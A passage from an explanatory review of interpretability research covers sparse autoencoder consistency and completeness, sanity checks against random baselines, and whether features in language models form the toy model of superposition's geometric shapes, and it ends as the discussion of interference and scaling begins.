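If sparse autoencoders found a fixed list, training one twice should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the sixth layer of neurons in Pythia-160M. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. An algorithm paired the latents of one autoencoder with those of the other to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the dictionary vectors. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. The figure was 30 percent for autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama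 3 8B.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent it was paired with in the other dictionary responds to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English, and the two have a similarity of only 0.10. On average, though, latents that appeared in more runs had more accurate descriptions.

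Each run may find a different part of one long list of features, but those features can't all be equally likely to get a latent. If they were, a latent would have a 58 percent chance of being absent from any other run, and about a 1 percent chance (0.58⁸) of being absent from eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, and about 35 percent of latents appeared in only one. The results fit better with a core of latents that most runs find and a long tail that varies from run to run.

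Frequency partly explains which latents belong to the core. The most frequently active latents tend to appear in all nine runs, and the least frequently active tend to appear in only one. But Paulo and Belrose also found many frequently active latents that were not shared. The tail could consist of real features, of which each run happens to find some, or of arbitrary ways of dividing up what remains.

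Part of the variation comes from the training method. The overlap was greater with longer training and with an L1 penalty rather than TopK, and smaller with larger dictionaries. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used L1 autoencoders with smaller dictionaries, had found that more than 90 percent of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the loss, which are solutions that no small change to the weights can improve.

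### London boroughs and rare elements

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were by looking for latents for concepts that the model demonstrably knows. They gave the model a short phrase naming a concept, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Claude describe each one. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to that concept. The model can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

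How often a concept occurs in text largely determines whether it has a latent. The researchers checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common elements almost always had a latent, while rare ones did not. For each dictionary, the researchers calculated the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent. This frequency was consistently a little below one divided by the number of latents in use. In the largest dictionary, it was roughly once in 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require about a billion latents in use and correspondingly more training data.

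When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of latents in use, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. All three dictionaries came from the same model, so the threshold depends on the size of the dictionary and doesn't show where the model's own list of features ends. The result is consistent with a very long list, from which a dictionary captures the common features first. It would also be consistent with a model that has no definite list, if an autoencoder divides common topics more finely than rare ones.

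A reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A latent could be missing because the concept was too rare in the model's training data or in the autoencoder's. It is unclear which, because Anthropic trained the autoencoders on text much like the model's own.

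### What the dictionaries leave unexplained

Even the best reconstructions differ from the original activation vectors. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, this error shrank slowly as the dictionaries grew. At every size, between 35 and 44 latents were active on an average input.

| Latents | Mean squared error | Preserved share of the layer's contribution to predictions |
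|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but its error is still 42 percent as large. The first doubling of dictionary size lowered the error by 0.50, and the last lowered it by only 0.07.

Missing latents account for some of the error. The dictionary with 768 latents has none for "make sure", and its error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 where the larger dictionary's "make sure" latent was active. The larger dictionary's error rose only half as much. If missing latents caused all of the error, a large enough dictionary would eliminate it.

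Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark called the remainder "dark matter" in the title of a 2024 paper. According to Chanin and colleagues, work by Engels and others found that not all of the error is linearly decomposable, so some of it may not be a sum of further directions that a larger dictionary could add. Features that need more than one dimension could produce such error, but so could the encoder. As the example with three arrows showed, an encoder can estimate the strengths of two active features incorrectly even when the activation vector is exactly the sum of their directions. Error that is not linearly decomposable is therefore weak evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

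### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers usually judge dictionaries by how well they reconstruct activations and how easy their latents are to describe. Two studies measured these scores in cases where there was little or no learned structure to find.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) compares trained transformers with random ones. A latent for a word or a group of words can describe something real even in a random network, because the network's activations still depend on the text and its random embeddings already place tens of thousands of tokens in far fewer dimensions. But if a random network gets an interpretability score similar to a trained network's, the score can't show that the trained network learned the feature in training.

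The other study used a trained language model but made parts of the autoencoder random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they left the dictionary vectors at their random starting values and trained only the encoder. In another, they froze the encoder's vectors instead. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, they let the dictionary vectors change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or higher.

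The soft-frozen dictionaries came close to the fully trained ones on every measure. With 160 active latents, they explained 79 percent of the variance, while the trained ones explained 85 percent. A language model that used descriptions of the latents to predict which passages would activate them was right 88 percent of the time for the soft-frozen dictionaries and 90 percent for the trained ones. The soft-frozen version also matched the trained one in a test of whether changing latents could make the model place Paris in Japan while leaving other facts about Paris intact.

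"Soft-frozen" is much less restrictive than it sounds, though. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting value, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in this layer. Training could therefore turn each vector a long way towards a useful direction.

The fully frozen versions are closer to a random baseline and did clearly worse on several measures. They explained 58 and 60 percent of the variance. On the fact-editing test, the version with random dictionary vectors scored between 0.57 and 0.62, while trained dictionaries scored between 0.72 and 0.74. But in a test of how well a single latent detects a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, random dictionary vectors did as well as trained ones; at one setting, both reached 70 percent accuracy. Among so many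 latents, some will match almost any concept. So trained dictionaries capture something that random ones miss, but some popular tests can't detect it. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders.

### Failures on artificial data

Conjecture's early experiment on artificial data had been encouraging, but later ones with more crowded data have mostly failed.

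Korznikov and colleagues represented 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them. Three other recent designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only three of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features, so the other failures came from the designs themselves.

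In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 6 percent of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other designs recovered between 7 and 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. The shortfall is smaller when measured by activity, because in this distribution the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all activity, and the most common 43 percent for about 99 percent. Still, the autoencoders missed rare features that existed, which is a reason not to conclude that Claude lacks a feature because its dictionary has no latent for it.

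In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) investigated when autoencoders recover the true features and when they merge them. The data contained 256 features in 64 dimensions. Some formed pairs in which one feature occurred only with the other, like "short" and "starts with S". Theory predicts that the best dictionary for two such features merges them, with one latent for the general feature and one for the combination.

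None of the 200 autoencoders in the main experiment recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met the definition of a merger. Nearly all of them reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with vectors that pointed between the true directions. For a typical feature, the most similar latent had a similarity of 0.47 to 0.73. Latents were also active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. Doubling the training time at one setting made no difference, and switching to the usual training method didn't either. Plascencia used that method to train 3,300 more autoencoders, which covered every planned combination of penalty, dictionary size and share of paired features. Even the best combination recovered only 4.6 percent of the features on average. The share of paired features made little difference, so absorption was not the main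 obstacle here.

These results show that a trained autoencoder may reach a solution very different from the theoretical best, and that nearly perfect reconstruction can hide this. They don't directly describe the dictionaries for large models. On an average input, between 23 and 48 percent of Plascencia's latents were active, compared with less than 0.03 percent in the dictionaries for Claude, so a researcher would notice such a diffuse solution there. The experiment also used only one set of random directions and the basic autoencoder with an L1 penalty.

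The number of features active at once may explain much of the difference between the experiments. As in the earlier estimate for random directions, interference from k active features in n dimensions is roughly √(k/n) when each feature has strength 1.

| Experiment | Dimensions | Features | Active on average | Interference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 256 | 512 | about 5 | 0.14 | nearly all recovered |
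| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | 4 to 8 | 0.25 to 0.35 | at most 4.6% recovered |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 0.45 | 99.9% with TopK, 0.1% with BatchTopK |

The criteria for recovery differ, and the TopK result shows that crowding alone doesn't determine whether recovery succeeds. But a theoretical analysis by Cui and colleagues also suggests that crowding hinders recovery. It found that sparse autoencoders can't fully recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports. If 160 features are active at once in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the estimate is 0.26, which is closer to the estimates for the failures than to the one for Conjecture's success.

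### Failures of the method and of the theory

In all these artificial experiments, a fixed list existed by construction, but most autoencoders failed to find it. Their failure to find a unique, complete and atomic list in a language model is therefore poor evidence that the model has none. It is also poor evidence against superposition, which requires more features than dimensions but not that there be only one good way to list them. Without a unique list, though, features are harder to count. If "blue square" may count as a feature alongside "blue" and "square", the number of features in a layer depends on the dictionary, and so does any estimate of how far it exceeds the number of dimensions.

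The toy model's assumption that features are independent holds up worst. Many properties of text imply others, and Chanin and colleagues show that in this case a dictionary other than the true list has a lower loss, so more latents or more computing power won't fix the problem.

Changes to the autoencoder might help. According to Plascencia's review of earlier work, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries, reduced absorption on artificial data in which specific features occur only together with general ones. But they were among the designs that recovered less than a tenth of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' test, where the features were independent but unequally common. TopK autoencoders did best on that test, but Paulo and Belrose found TopK latents less consistent between runs than those of the older L1 autoencoders. None of these designs reliably recovers features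 that are both correlated and unequally common. If one did, and still gave a different list each time it was trained on the same language model, that would be much better evidence that the model has no fixed list.

Like Paulo and Belrose, Leask and colleagues argue that a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. For example, a small dictionary may be better for finding everything about San Francisco, and a large one for distinguishing its neighbourhoods.

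Even a clearly described latent can be an unreliable way to change a model's behaviour. Hoang and colleagues removed individual latents from Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the model's scores for the next token changed. Few latents changed the scores in a consistent direction. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than latents involved in copying words from the prompt. Some of this inconsistency is expected, since a latent that helps with copying should favour whichever word the model has to copy. But it means that a description of what activates a latent doesn't predict what changing it will do.

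## Do features in large models form the shapes seen in the toy model?

In the toy model, the directions of features in superposition form regular shapes such as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. If large models arranged their features the same way, researchers could use a few known directions to predict where others lie and which features interfere. Elhage and colleagues cautioned from the start that the structure seems "too elegant to be true" in some ways, and that there was a good chance it is at least partly specific to the toy model.

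### Fractions of a dimension

The shapes are clearest when all features are independent, equally important and equally dense. To measure how crowded each feature is, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. The numerator shows whether the network represents the feature, and the denominator shows how many features share its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has a dimensionality of 1.

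If all directions have length 1, the denominator is 1 plus the sum of the squared dot products with the other features. For the simplest shapes, this gives the following values.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Squared dot products with the others | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3 × 1/9 = 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
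| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.5 | 2/5 |

In every row, the dimensionality equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of features.

The main experiment used networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, trained on data of different densities. Elhage and colleagues estimated how many features each network stored by adding up the squared lengths of all the directions. Dividing 30 by this number gives the average number of dimensions per feature. As the density fell, the average declined unevenly. It stayed at 1 for a while and then, over a wide range of densities, at 1/2, where the network stored about 60 features as antipodal pairs.

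The dimensionalities of individual features showed more plateaus, at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, and at 0 for features the network had not learned. The value 3/8 corresponds to the square antiprism, which holds eight features in three dimensions and looks like a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees.

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons arrange themselves on the surface of a sphere when they repel one another. The connection comes from the part of the loss that covers inputs with a single active feature. If the network stores a fixed number of equally important features with directions of length 1 and no biases, the feature benefit is constant and only interference is left to minimise. Training then in effect spreads repelling points over a sphere, although the strength of the repulsion follows a somewhat unusual rule.

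For five electrons, the solution is a triangle around the equator with one point at each pole. Elhage and colleagues found features with a dimensionality of 2/3, which belong to triangles, and 1/2, which belong to pairs, rather than the 3/5 each that an even split of three dimensions among five features would give. The pair lies at right angles to the plane of the triangle, so the two groups do not interfere. Many larger solutions split into small shapes in the same way, which may explain why a network with 30 dimensions produces shapes familiar from three dimensions.

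### A proof for the toy model

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral Superposition* why the plateaus fall at these fractions. They trained 3,200 toy networks, each with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, at densities from 1 down to 0.01. In all of them, the features' dimensionalities added up to approximately m, the number of dimensions. The sum can't exceed m, so the networks were using nearly all their capacity.

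Ivanov and colleagues consider the matrix F = WWᵀ, which has one row and one column per dimension. They prove that when the sum is exactly m, every feature direction is an eigenvector of F, meaning that F stretches it by some factor λ without turning it. Eigenvectors with different factors are at right angles, so the features fall into groups that do not interfere with one another. Within a group, the directions form a tight frame, meaning that together they cover every direction of their subspace equally. The dimensionality of a feature is then |Wᵢ|²/λ.

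If a group has p features of length 1 in d dimensions, λ is p/d and each feature has a dimensionality of d/p, as in the table. For a triangle with a pair at right angles to it, λ is 3/2 in the triangle's plane and 2 along the pair's axis, which gives the observed dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2.

A tight frame does not always determine the shape. For example, six features in a plane could form a hexagon or two triangles at any angle to each other, and each feature would have a dimensionality of 1/3 in both cases. The exception is the simplex, which consists of d + 1 evenly spaced features in d dimensions, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron.

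The result also depends on the network filling its space exactly. At the lowest densities, the networks fell slightly short, and some features spread over several groups. This matters for large models, where features are active even less often. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, an average of 41 out of about 16,000 latents are active, a density of about 0.0026, which is about a quarter of the lowest that Ivanov and colleagues tested. They have confirmed only in toy models that networks fill their space, and they write that nobody has directly measured whether features in real models fall into separate groups.

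### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues also examined features that differ in density or are correlated. Five equal features, each with a density of 0.05, form a regular pentagon in two dimensions. The other features moved away from one that was made more common and closer to it when it was made rarer. Below a certain density, the rare feature disappeared and the other four formed two antipodal pairs. Small differences between features therefore distort the regular shapes, while larger ones replace one shape with another.

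To study correlation, *Toy Models of Superposition* grouped features into bundles, such as fur, ears and eyes, whose members were always active together but with independent strengths. When there was room, training placed the members of a bundle at right angles to one another. With less room, it placed them side by side, so that they interfered positively, and with still less, it merged them. For two merged features a and b, the network stored their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and discarded the difference, (a - b)/√2, so it could no longer tell them apart.

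One experiment used three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. When the features were sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became denser, each pair gradually merged, until the network did the same thing as principal component analysis. By contrast, features that were never active together tended to share dimensions and point in opposite directions, which lets a ReLU remove the interference.

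These results lead to two expectations about large models. First, which features share a dimension should depend on the data rather than chance. Correlations in the data make similar combinations likely each time a model is trained, so researchers probably can't identify polysemantic neurons by training a model twice and checking which combinations changed. Second, features that occur together should be nearly perpendicular if the model has room. In a larger toy network with two bundles, the features within each bundle were nearly perpendicular even though the whole network was in superposition. If large models did the same, simple methods such as principal component analysis would work on text about a single topic.

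### Neighbourhoods in Claude and Gemma

The latents extracted from language models don't form the shapes seen in the toy model. Latents for related things tend to have similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues noticed in their one-layer transformer.

Templeton and colleagues explored several such neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet, ranking latents by the cosine similarity of their dictionary vectors. The nearest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge latent include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park are further away, and those for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. The neighbours of an immunology latent form groups for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, and vaccines, with a separate group for immunity in the legal sense.

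Part of this closeness may come from the autoencoder. Latents produced by splitting, such as the eleven for San Francisco, resemble one another, as would separate latents for blue squares and blue circles. The model's own features could be nearly perpendicular even if the latents built from them were not.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested whether latents that occur together also lie close together. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and ran the model on 50,000 documents. For each pair of latents, they recorded how often both were active within the same 256 tokens. They then grouped the latents using these counts but not the latents' directions. With three groups, one was most active on code and mathematics, another on short messages and dialogue, and the third on scientific papers.

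The groups occupied different regions of the activation space. When the researchers also grouped the latents by direction, the two groupings matched 954 standard deviations better than chance. A simple classifier also predicted a latent's group from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. These numbers rule out coincidence but don't measure how strong the relationship is. The result supports the toy model's more general claim that correlations in the data influence where features lie.

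The overall shape of the dictionary differs from that of the simplest toy networks. Li and colleagues found that the variance of its feature directions falls steadily from the widest dimension to the narrowest, roughly as a power law. If features formed only triangles, pairs and similar shapes, the variance would be about equal in every dimension the features use. In layer 12, the exponent is -0.47, so the hundredth-widest dimension has about a ninth of the variance of the widest. The decline is gentler in the first and last layers the researchers report.

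The researchers also looked for small shapes that reflect relations between concepts, such as a parallelogram formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". An initial search among the latents found mostly noise. They then examined activations for pairs of words with known relations, such as countries and their capitals. These activations varied most with word length, which obscured relations such as Austria to Vienna and Switzerland to Bern. Parallelograms and trapezoids became clearer when the researchers kept only the directions that best separated the relations. Some improvement was to be expected, since the method selects directions that separate the relations it is given. A parallelogram that reflects meaning is also a different structure from the toy model's shapes, in which the features are unrelated.

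### Circles and simplices

Some groups of features form recognisable shapes. The best-known are the circles that Joshua Engels and colleagues found in language models for the days of the week and the months of the year. Li and colleagues describe these as cases in which several latents appear to reconstruct a single multidimensional feature. A day's position on the circle takes two coordinates to specify, and neither is meaningful without the other.

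In the language models, the days of the week form a circle in calendar order. This circle can look like a shape from the toy model, because seven evenly spaced directions in a plane form a regular heptagon, so each direction has a dimensionality of 2/7. But in the simplest toy experiments, the features are independent and interchangeable, so any order around the heptagon would be equally good.

Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* concludes that explanations based on superposition are incomplete. Describing features only as nearly perpendicular leaves out where each one lies, which the essay considers likely to be very important for the model's computation. It is less clear how common such structures are. In a comment on the essay, a researcher reports examining about 2,000 clusters of latents in the language model Mistral 7B and finding only those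 for days and months clearly interesting. The commenter adds that the search method, the models or the autoencoders may have been too limited to reveal more.

Kiho Park and colleagues found another kind of structure. In their account, the members of a category, such as kinds of animal, form a simplex or a more complicated polytope (a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions), and concepts at different levels of a hierarchy are at right angles. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* points out that these polytopes differ from the regular ones in the toy model. The shared vocabulary is misleading, because almost any four points in a space with thousands of dimensions form a tetrahedron of some kind. The toy model's tetrahedron is regular and centred at zero. More importantly, it fits four features into three dimensions, whereas a category's simplex may use as many dimensions as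 the category has members.

No study appears to have found the toy model's regular shapes among the features of a large model. The most direct test would calculate each feature's dimensionality, but this requires a complete list of features, since the denominator is a sum over all of them. Missing features would make the value too high, and near-duplicates would make it too low. For example, eleven almost identical latents would each get about 1/11, even if they all represented a single feature with its own dimension.

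The dimensionalities of all the latents in a dictionary can't add up to more than the number of dimensions in the layer. Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the average dimensionality of 16,000 latents is at most about 0.14. This is well below 3/8, the lowest nonzero plateau that Elhage and colleagues identified. If the latents are features, most of them must be more crowded than features in any of the toy model's named shapes, although a small group could still form one.

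### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

The toy model formed regular shapes in experiments where its features were independent, which may be why these shapes do not match the ones in language models. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training almost the same toy network on features with realistic correlations.

The researchers took the 10,000 most common words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, after excluding very frequent ones such as prepositions. Each word is a feature, with the value 1 if it appears anywhere in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and 0 if it does not. This format, known as a bag of words, ignores word order and how often each word occurs. They trained a network of the same form as the toy model, with 10,000 inputs and m dimensions, on about 1.6 million passages. They therefore know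 every feature and its direction, but the correlations between features come from real text.

For a single word i, the network's output is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum covers all other words. This sum is the interference. If words are independent, it is noise, which a ReLU and a negative bias can partly remove. If words tend to appear together, it also carries information about whether word i is present.

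Suppose two words always appear together and the network has one dimension for them. It can give both a direction of 1/√2. When the words appear, each output gets 1/2 from its own word and 1/2 from the other through constructive interference, so both outputs are exactly 1. An antipodal pair would be the worst choice because the two words would cancel each other every time they appeared. Sharing a direction is a disadvantage only if one word appears alone, because both outputs are then 1/2 and the network cannot distinguish the two words.

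The same reasoning applies to larger groups. If the words vary together in only m independent ways, the network can reconstruct all of them from m dimensions, without a ReLU. The interference on each word is then (1 - |Wᵢ|²)xᵢ, which is the part of the signal that the word's own direction does not supply. Real text only approximates this condition, since its words vary mostly along a limited number of directions. Prieto and colleagues call a feature linearly superposed if it shares dimensions with other features but a linear decoder can still recover it.

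### Months, Christmas and the Beatles

The months of the year are the clearest case. In WikiText, January appears more often in the same passage as December and February than as August. Principal component analysis of the months' appearances in the text places them in a circle, even without a network. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the learned directions for the months form the same circle. No two of these directions are at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovers the months with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

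Seasonal words line up with the months they accompany. "Christmas" lies near "December", so "December" raises the output for "Christmas". If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions almost cancel because they point all around the circle, so the network doesn't wrongly output "Christmas". On its own, the word "Christmas" produces an output of only 0.2. In 81 percent of the passages that contain it, the other words bring the output closer to 1.

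The network depends even more on context for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members. These words are too rare to get nearly separate dimensions. When "Beatles" appears alone, the network barely reconstructs it. In real passages, the R² for these words is above 0.5, because they usually appear with one another. Interference improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 percent of the passages that contained it. When related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppress the interference that would otherwise produce a false reading.

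The months are an unusually tidy example, because filtering remains essential for many words. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover only the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words reached this level only with a nonlinear decoder. More than half the vocabulary remains, and the network presumably reconstructed most of those words less well.

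A network can also place a word near related words without storing it accurately. In a network with 200 dimensions, words for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology form separate groups within a larger science cluster, although the network reconstructs many of them poorly. Even words with an R² below 0.3 lie near related words. Training seems to place a rare word near related words before the network can tell them apart. If language models do the same, a cluster of related directions is evidence about the statistics of text, but little evidence of how precisely the model represents each concept.

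### Width and weight decay

The same data can produce either a circle or the toy model's regular shapes, depending on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on twelve artificial features with the same cyclic correlations as the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, much as a linear network does. With six to ten, it formed antipodal pairs, as the original toy model does. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension and the structure disappeared.

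In the Wikipedia networks, clusters of related words were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800. Adding weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, brought the clusters back at 800 dimensions. Constructive interference allows smaller weights because words help to reconstruct one another. In the two-word example, the squared lengths of the directions add up to 1, compared with 2 for an antipodal pair. More generally, an arrangement that filters interference needs a total squared length of roughly one per stored word, while one that relies entirely on constructive interference needs only one per dimension. Developers usually train language models with weight decay, so this could help explain why related latents cluster in them.

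Widening the networks also affected groups of words differently. The months moved to nearly perpendicular directions, while the Roman numerals from one to ten still formed an ordered curve. A single layer can therefore contain some groups that are nearly free of interference and others that depend on it.

The main findings do not depend on one collection of text. Networks trained on OpenWebText, a set of web pages, also produced clusters and a circle for the days of the week. A two-layer transformer trained to list, at every position in a text, all the words that had appeared so far also developed clusters and a circle of months. Its architecture is closer to a language model's, but it was still trained to remember words rather than predict the next one.

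### A map of American cities

Correlations can't explain every circle. Prieto and colleagues show this with a network that learns modular addition, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Each pair of numbers appears only once in the data, so no number appears more often with one partner than with another. The network still places the numbers on circles.

To account for such cases, the paper distinguishes between two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something is there, such as the word "January". A value-coding feature indicates a quantity, such as an angle or a longitude. If a network represents the sine and cosine of an angle along two directions, plotting many examples produces a circle. The circle comes from the quantity itself and doesn't require more features than dimensions, so it is not a sign of superposition.

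The researchers demonstrated this with the 1,000 largest cities in the United States. A network received pairs of cities, without their coordinates, and learned to predict which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. A linear probe trained on some of the cities still predicted the coordinates of others with an average R² of 0.98, and plotting these predictions gave a map of the country.

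They then tested whether the network used these coordinates. Its normal accuracy was 97.9 percent. When they kept only the coordinate directions, accuracy was still 93.2 percent. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 22.4 percent, not far above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing among eight equally common answers. The results were similar for the modular addition network, which scored 94.0 percent with only the sine and cosine directions and 3.1 percent without them.

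Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether an arrangement matches how often its members occur together. If it does, superposition is a plausible explanation. If the members are uncorrelated, the network has probably learned a quantity. The check separates the Wikipedia months from the map of cities, but it is less helpful for the circles in language models. Neighbouring days and months occur together in text, and a model may also need their order to answer questions about dates, so either explanation would put the days in calendar order. Ivanov and colleagues favour the explanation based on order for the days of the week. They suggest that a model puts the days in a shared subspace because it needs to represent the relationships between them.

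Circles of this kind contradict the idea that every feature is a single direction, but not necessarily the idea of linear representation, because a position on a circle is still a sum of two directions, weighted by the sine and cosine. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, but accepts that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry and notes that sparse coding can still help to find features with several dimensions. Such features do make the usual way of counting features less reliable, because seven latents for the days of the week may be seven features or seven points on one two-dimensional feature.

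### Regular shapes and the statistics of text

The prediction that features form regular shapes has so far failed in large models. Researchers have found clusters, circles and irregular simplices instead, and the dictionary for Gemma is too crowded for most of its latents to form the shapes that Elhage and colleagues identified. The toy model produces those shapes only under conditions that language does not meet, so these findings don't strictly refute it. In the original toy-model experiments, the shapes bent or collapsed when features differed in density or occurred together.

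The broader prediction, that geometry depends on the statistics of the data and the available space, has held up better. Li and colleagues found that latents that occur together in Gemma also lie in similar directions. The Wikipedia networks show how training can produce this arrangement. Their behaviour at different widths resembles the sequence that Elhage and colleagues saw with correlated features, from right angles to positive overlap to merging. In the original account, interference is mainly a problem to keep small or filter out, but in the Wikipedia networks it often improves the reconstruction.

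But the bag-of-words network is itself a toy, with the same simplified task as the original. Its loss falls when it guesses "Beatles" from the band members' surnames, whereas a language model's loss would fall only if the guess improved its prediction of later text. The clusters and circles were also known before the study, so it offers an explanation after the fact rather than a successful prediction. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out much of what language models represent, and that they can't yet say mathematically when constructive interference or filtering will dominate. Their experiments show that correlations are enough to produce clusters and circles, but not that correlations produced the ones in Claude, Gemma or Mistral.

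## Does interference in large models behave as the toy model predicts?

If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some interference is unavoidable, whatever shapes the features form. According to the toy model, this interference should shrink at a predictable rate as the layer gets wider, and it should make the network easier to fool with small changes to its input. Researchers can measure both effects.

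### The least possible overlap

Suppose a layer has m dimensions and represents r features, with r larger than m and every direction of length 1. The overlap of two features is the dot product of their directions. Averaged over all pairs, the squared overlap can't be smaller than

(r - m) / (m(r - 1))

This result, a form of the Welch bound, follows from the m eigenvalues of the matrix F = WWᵀ. They add up to r because each of the r directions has squared length 1. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of features, including each feature with itself. If m numbers add up to r, the sum of their squares is smallest when each is r/m, which gives r²/m. The dot products of features with themselves contribute r to the sum, leaving at least r²/m - r for the r(r - 1) ordered pairs of different features. Dividing this remainder by the number of pairs gives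 the bound.

The three arrows at 120 degrees reach this bound. With r = 3 and m = 2, the bound is 1/4, which is the square of the dot product between any two arrows, -1/2. When r is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/m, which is also the average for random directions, so even the best arrangement in a crowded layer has only slightly less overlap than a random one.

We can infer little about the shapes that features form from their average overlap, because very different arrangements can have the same average. For example, with twice as many features as dimensions, antipodal pairs reach the bound exactly, although each feature overlaps completely with one other feature and not at all with the rest.

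To get from overlap to interference, one also needs to know how many features are active and how strongly. Crosstalk is the total interference on one feature's reading from all the other active features. In the noise approximation of Guo and colleagues, its variance is the number of active features, times the mean square of their strengths, times the mean squared overlap. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, the lowest possible mean squared overlap is 9,000/(1,000 × 9,999), or about 0.0009. If 50 features are active, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the mean square of a strength is 4/3 and the variance of the crosstalk is

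50 × 4/3 × 0.0009 = 0.06

The standard deviation is then about 0.25, compared with a mean strength of 1. About 2 percent of the inactive features would read above 0.5, giving roughly 200 false readings alongside 50 real ones. A bias of -1 would remove nearly all the false readings but would also silence about half of the active features. Doubling the width to 2,000 lowers the standard deviation to 0.16 and the number of false readings above 0.5 to about 11.

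### Loss and width in the toy model

If interference causes a network's errors, its loss should fall as 1/m, where m is the network's width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses this to explain part of a neural scaling law, the observation that a language model's loss falls as a power law as the model grows.

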